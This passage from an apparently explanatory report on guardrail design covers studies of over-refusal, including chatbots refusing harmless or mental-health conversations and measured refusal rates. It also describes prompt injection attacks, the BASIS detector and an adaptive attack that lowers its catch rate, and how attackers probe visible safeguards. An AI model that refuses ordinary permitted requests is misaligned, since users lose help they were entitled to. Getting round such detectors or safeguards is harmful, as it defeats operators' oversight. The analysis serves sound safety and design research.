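| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
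| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, a drop about 59% smaller. Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points and transparency by 1.53. An operator can keep the override and still get some of that benefit by writing a template for each category of trigger and stating the reason in it. But the reason can only be as specific as the category, and it will be wrong whenever the trigger misfires.

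### How much the motive matters

Zheng and colleagues conclude that guardrail designers should put more effort into wording refusals well than into detecting intent. One reason is that the type of reply accounted for far more of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness than the user's motive did (η² = 0.219 versus 0.0004).

They also report that participants with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than those with harmless ones. The published coefficients don't support this for direct refusals. In this design, the motive and the type of reply together determine a participant's group, so the regression can't separate the effect of the group from the combined effect of motive and refusal, and only the total for each combination can be interpreted. Based on those totals, satisfaction with a direct refusal was 0.66 points higher when the motive was malicious, and ethical appropriateness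 was about 1.1 points higher. For partial compliance, satisfaction differed by only 0.02 points. People were apparently more willing to accept a direct refusal when they had been assigned a malicious motive, so intent matters more than the η² of 0.0004 suggests, though less than the type of reply.

The questions limit what an operator can conclude from the study. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", which no sensible guardrail would refuse. The ratings therefore mainly show how people react to over-refusal, and are little evidence of how they react when a system declines to help them build a weapon. Participants were also playing a part, so they lost nothing when a chatbot refused.

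The study also did not test whether partial compliance is safe. The researchers had screened every reply, including the full answers, to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so holding back details protected nobody. To answer a dangerous question safely, the model would have to judge correctly which details to leave out.

Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, even though partial compliance hides the fact that it is a refusal. They saw only one exchange, with a prewritten reply, so they had little chance of noticing this. People who talk to a chatbot every day might notice, and some find that kind of reply worse than a plain refusal.

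### Refusing help with harm and refusing to engage

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

One user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He had wanted a conversation, and was left feeling that the system was no longer on his side and wondering what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user described the first refusal she received as shaming. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

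The survey ratings were milder than the interviews. On a scale from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7), users gave refusals an average of 3.64 and professionals gave them 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49). One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, though. Others had no such access or feared that calling a crisis line would bring the police. The sample was small, and the researchers took the scenarios from news reports and online posts, which tend to describe bad experiences.

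Someone who says they are thinking about suicide usually isn't asking for anything forbidden. A guardrail may need to block a request for methods of self-harm, but it does damage if it ends the conversation because someone says they are in danger. A trigger that reacts only to the subject will treat both cases the same way.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested how eight models respond to such disclosures, using 1,504 posts from a Reddit support forum and two other collections of social media posts. Without special instructions, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B failed to engage with 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o mini with 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models' rates were mostly very low.

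Models that rarely refused still gave faulty replies. A language model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing uncritically with a harmful belief. On the Reddit posts, between 17.8% and 63.9% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model.

Goel and colleagues then told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, but not how to respond. Llama's refusal rate on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Google's Gemma 3 27B became more attentive on one collection of posts, while the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included irrelevant support services and unsuitable advice to escalate.

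A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. It had the model acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person was safe and help them reach suitable support. With the protocol alone, the share of faulty replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection. With both the protocol and the label, it fell in all 24, to between 1.9% and 3.3% on the Reddit posts.

The researchers also removed the models' refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done. They had calculated the direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide, yet it predicted which disclosures Phi and Llama would refuse. The table compares removing the direction with using the protocol, on Reddit posts selected to include many that the model had refused. All figures are percentages.

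| | Phi refused | Phi faulty | Llama refused | Llama faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.3 | 44.7 | 34.0 | 48.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 71.9 |
| Label and protocol | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Preventing refusals made the replies worse, because the models engaged without being able to do so well. The protocol also did more than prevent refusals. When the researchers restored the part of Phi's refusal signal that the protocol had suppressed, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of the replies were faulty.

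The size of the improvement should be treated with some caution, because the protocol includes several of the things that the checklist rewards, and a checklist can't measure whether a reply helped anyone. The tests also used single posts, whereas a person in crisis may say more as a conversation goes on. Even so, the results suggest a better use for a trigger in this setting. When the software detects a disclosure, it could add the protocol to the model's instructions instead of discarding the reply, and keep the override for requests for methods. The operator would then rely on the model's wording, with no guarantee of what it will say.

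### What a fixed text does better

Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed had reasons to prefer fixed wording. The user who had felt shamed by a direct refusal still liked it better than a reply that quietly changed the subject, because she could tell when she was being refused. She called the change of subject "camouflage" and said it made the chatbot's supportive voice harder to trust. This is a serious objection to partial compliance, which works by not telling users that something is being withheld.

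Professionals generally supported sending people to human help because they considered a model's replies too unpredictable in a crisis. A clinician can check every word and telephone number in a fixed message before anyone receives it. The operator can record which version each user saw and replace a bad version everywhere at once. Fixed messages also make it easier to check compliance with laws such as California's SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws will encourage companies to choose standard messages that are easy to defend in court over ones that suit the person.

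A fixed refusal also stays the same whatever the user says. Roleplay turned some of Bosco and Srinivasan's steered replies back into helpful ones, but it wouldn't work on a template. Neither would an explanation from a nurse or a security engineer with a good reason for asking.

Better wording can reduce part of the harm. Users preferred messages that attributed the refusal to the system's limits over ones that implied they had done something wrong. One user mentioned the companion app Replika, which says "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." A professional suggested asking the person which of two crisis services they would rather use, so that they still have a choice. A template can include both ideas, but the operator needs a different kind of intervention to give the user an answer to the original question.

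### Safe completion

In 2025, OpenAI proposed safe completion, which trains a model based on the content of its answer instead of whether it said yes or no. Goel and colleagues describe such approaches as withholding harmful assistance while preserving appropriate help, and see their findings as consistent with that aim.

An invented scoring rule shows how the incentive changes. Suppose a user asks about a toxic chemical, and training gives each reply a score for safety and a score for usefulness, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

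| Reply | Safety | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full production instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hazards, storage and first aid, with no production steps | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If training only rewarded the model for refusing dangerous subjects, the second reply would get the full reward and the third would get none. When training scores replies on their content, the third scores highest, and the model only has to assess what the reply would enable someone to do, rather than whether the user is a chemist or a poisoner.

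The usual training methods seem to push models away from partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues examined five reward models, which score replies during training, and also used GPT-4o as a judge. These scorers often ranked partial compliance lowest among the kinds of refusal, and when the user's motive was malicious, several ranked direct refusal highest of all. Across the nine chat models they tested, partial compliance was less common than the other kinds of refusal. A developer who wants more of it, or an honest version that states what it leaves out, would have to change what the training rewards.

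In the suicide study, both the label and the removal of the refusal direction reduced refusals without improving the replies. Training that only penalised refusals could have the same effect, so the developer also needs a good standard for what the replies say.

Safe completion doesn't give an operator any new guarantee, because the model still writes every word. Its failures may also be harder to spot than an ordinary jailbreak, since a reply with one detail it should have left out can look much like a good one. Users won't necessarily see it as a better answer either. Tang and colleagues count replies of this type as refusals if they change the topic.

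A trigger that runs on the prompt can cancel the benefit completely, because it sends the template before the model can write its safety advice. An operator with a model trained this way has a good reason to run the trigger on the reply instead.

### Overriding only when the model would fail

Another way to reduce what users lose is to keep the fixed refusal but use it only when the model's own response would be bad. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to process. For example, a customer review that a model is supposed to classify as positive or negative might contain a command to do something else.

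Most detectors reject the whole input when they find such a command. But the model may ignore the command and classify the review correctly, in which case the rejection achieves nothing and the operator loses the result. BASIS therefore uses two probes. One estimates whether the input contains an injected instruction, and the other estimates whether the model will follow it. The software rejects the input only if both scores are high:

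reject if p_exist > τ_p and p_breach > τ_b

Both probes read the model's attention while it processes the prompt, before it writes anything. A model has many attention heads, each of which spreads its attention over the earlier tokens in its own way. For each head, Qin and colleagues calculate how much of the attention at the last token goes to the operator's instructions rather than to the data:

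ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

S_ins is the total attention on the instructions, and S_data is the total on the data. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the instructions, 0.1 on the data and the rest on formatting tokens, ρ is 0.75. If an injected command draws attention to the data, so that the instructions get 0.1 and the data gets 0.3, ρ falls to 0.25.

Detecting the command was easy, and about ten attention heads were enough in Qwen3 8B. Predicting whether the model would follow it typically took 100 to 300 heads. The detection score predicted attack success poorly, with an AUROC of 0.707, while the probe dedicated to that prediction reached 0.953.

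The next table shows results for Qwen3 8B on sentiment classification, with 500 attacks against each version of the operator's instructions. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Operator's instructions | Attacks the model resists | Of these, rejected anyway | Attacks that succeed | Of these, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 322 | 40 | 178 | 8 |
| With separate roles | 235 | 21 | 265 | 19 |
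| With markers around the data | 457 | 42 | 43 | 9 |
| Strongest version | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A detector that rejects every injection would have rejected all 500 inputs in each row. With the strongest instructions, which repeat the task and add an explicit safety rule, none of those rejections would have prevented a successful injection.

Qin and colleagues report missed attacks as a share of all attacks, so the rate looks low when the model resists most attacks. With markers around the data, the published rate is 1.8%, but the nine missed attacks are about a fifth of the 43 that succeeded. Across six models and four tasks, BASIS caught an average of 93.2% of the successful attacks and needlessly rejected an average of 18.4% of the others. Translation was the hardest task, with 30.7% needlessly rejected.

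A single probe trained to predict success did nearly as well as the pair. It caught 92.9% of successful attacks and needlessly rejected 18.7% of the rest, so most of the benefit comes from predicting whether an attack will work rather than from using two probes. BASIS is also weaker against someone who can read its scores. In a test of 50 attempts on one task, an automated attack aimed at the probe that predicts success lowered the catch rate from 94.0% to 73.3%, and 24% of the attempts got through.

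The operator gives up some certainty in exchange for fewer refusals. A detector that rejects every injection it finds fails only if it misses one, whereas BASIS also fails if it finds an injected command but wrongly predicts that the model will resist it. Both mistakes count towards m in the bound on harm.

The same idea would be less useful in a guardrail for harmful requests. When BASIS correctly lets an attack through, the user gets a finished task, whereas a guardrail that lets through a harmful request the model would decline only replaces a template with the model's own refusal, which may be more informative. Predicting the outcome from the prompt is also less reliable if someone can add a prefill afterwards. ProbGuard avoids this problem by waiting for the first tokens of the reply.

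### Passing the request to a weaker model

With model switching, a flagged request goes to a different model, which answers as it normally would. Anthropic introduced this with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was far more capable than any model Anthropic had previously made generally available, and the company was concerned that people could use it to plan cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In their developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that switching to Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and biology let Anthropic release the new model sooner for everything else.

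Users lose less from a false alarm when the system switches to a weaker model than when it gives a fixed refusal. Suppose an answer from the stronger model is worth 1 to a user and an answer from the weaker model is worth 0.8. The user then loses 0.2 from a false alarm with switching and 1 with a fixed refusal, so an operator could accept five times as many false alarms for the same total loss. This helps explain why Anthropic could use classifiers that it describes as intentionally broad. The calculation doesn't apply to tasks that only the stronger model can do.

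Switching to a weaker model also changes the guarantee. After the trigger fires, the stronger model writes no more text, so its extra abilities can't contribute to the rest of the answer. The weaker model may still write something harmful, so the bound on harm has to include its failure rate. This is acceptable if the operator is mainly worried about what the stronger model can do that the weaker one can't, and Anthropic says it designed the safeguards to block that level of capability. For a request that no model should answer, a fixed refusal gives the operator a stronger guarantee.

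Anthropic has since extended switching to other models. The table shows which model takes over under the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Subject of the request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
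| Biology with both peaceful and harmful uses | Opus 5 | No switch | Opus 5 |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model | No switch | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious.

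### What users and developers receive

In Anthropic's own applications, users see a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect many later answers. Switching back may set off the classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation.

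Users can turn off automatic switching, but the classifier still runs. When it flags a request, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or choose to send it to a weaker model.

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to request switching to another model in every call. Otherwise, a refused request returns a refusal signal with no answer. At launch, the signal could give the category as "cyber", "bio" or "reasoning_extraction". Bricken and colleagues warn that developers can easily leave the setting out of calls made by a retry button or after a tool has run. In an application with several agents, only the agent that received the refusal switches models.

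If the classifier fires before any text has appeared, a streamed reply begins with the weaker model's answer and contains no marker, so a developer has to check the usage record to see which model replied. If it fires partway through, the text already sent stays, followed by a marker and the weaker model's continuation. The earlier text serves as a prefill, which Anthropic otherwise doesn't allow with Opus 4.8. This avoids an interruption, but the weaker model starts from an answer that the classifier flagged, which could make it more likely to comply, as prefills did in Kwon's study. Opus's own safety systems may catch the continuation.

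### Harmless requests that cause a switch

Anthropic's help pages describe how often switching happens but give no overall rate. Fable users who work on cybersecurity "should expect high fallback rates", even though the model can help with routine security tasks. Anthropic says that most requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 won't cause a switch. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured can't be used as an estimate, because their classifiers covered a much narrower set of requests.

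The rules at launch were deliberately broad. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Fable 5 would switch to Opus on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity, and acknowledged that harmless technical work would sometimes set off the classifiers. Users soon complained. One wrote that Fable's own suggestion to run a security review had triggered a switch. Another objected that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus, and that each switch meant stopping the reply, choosing Fable again and retrying. These are individual complaints and can't show how common the problem was.

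Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, 2026. According to its help page, the checks now cover a large fraction of the biology questions that Anthropic considers useful for both good and bad purposes, such as those on virology, toxicology and drug design. That is narrower than all of biology, though Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Flagged biology questions now go to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8, so users lose less to a false alarm than they did in June.

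Organisations with legitimate needs can also apply for access with fewer restrictions, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. These programmes verify who is asking, which a classifier can't determine from the request. But they help only organisations that apply and qualify, and the cybersecurity programme doesn't yet cover Opus 5.5.

### Hidden safeguards

The launch guide listed cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning as the three areas where Fable's classifiers would act. Fable also had safeguards for work on developing frontier language models, and users were not notified when these acted. After protests, Anthropic announced from its developer account on June 11, two days after the launch, that requests flagged for this reason would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 starting that week. frb reposted the statement in *Anthropic makes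 Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

Anthropic argued for hiding the safeguards because people can probe visible ones. Attackers learn from each notice that an attempt has failed, so the classifier has to be made robust before release, which takes time. A hidden safeguard reveals less, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests and wrongly flag very few. The company called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that visible safeguards would produce more false positives until the classifiers improved.

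Users replied that they need to know which model answered. One said that silent model switches had made it impossible to benchmark their own work. Another pointed out that when switches are visible, evaluators can sort results by model. Without that information, a developer might blame a poor result on the prompt, or publish a score for Fable that partly measures another model.

Anthropic has reason to worry about probing, since Hackett and Garraghan showed how much an outsider can learn from a recognisable block. But secrecy protects a safeguard only until someone compares enough answers to notice a difference. Meanwhile, the people it wrongly affects can't rephrase the question, choose another model or report the mistake, because they don't know that anything went wrong.

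An operator can make probing more expensive, without hiding anything, by charging for blocked requests. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September 2026, it had begun charging for those blocked by the biology, reasoning-extraction and model-development classifiers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says these classifiers have its lowest false positive rates, but a biologist whose harmless question triggers one now also pays for the blocked request.
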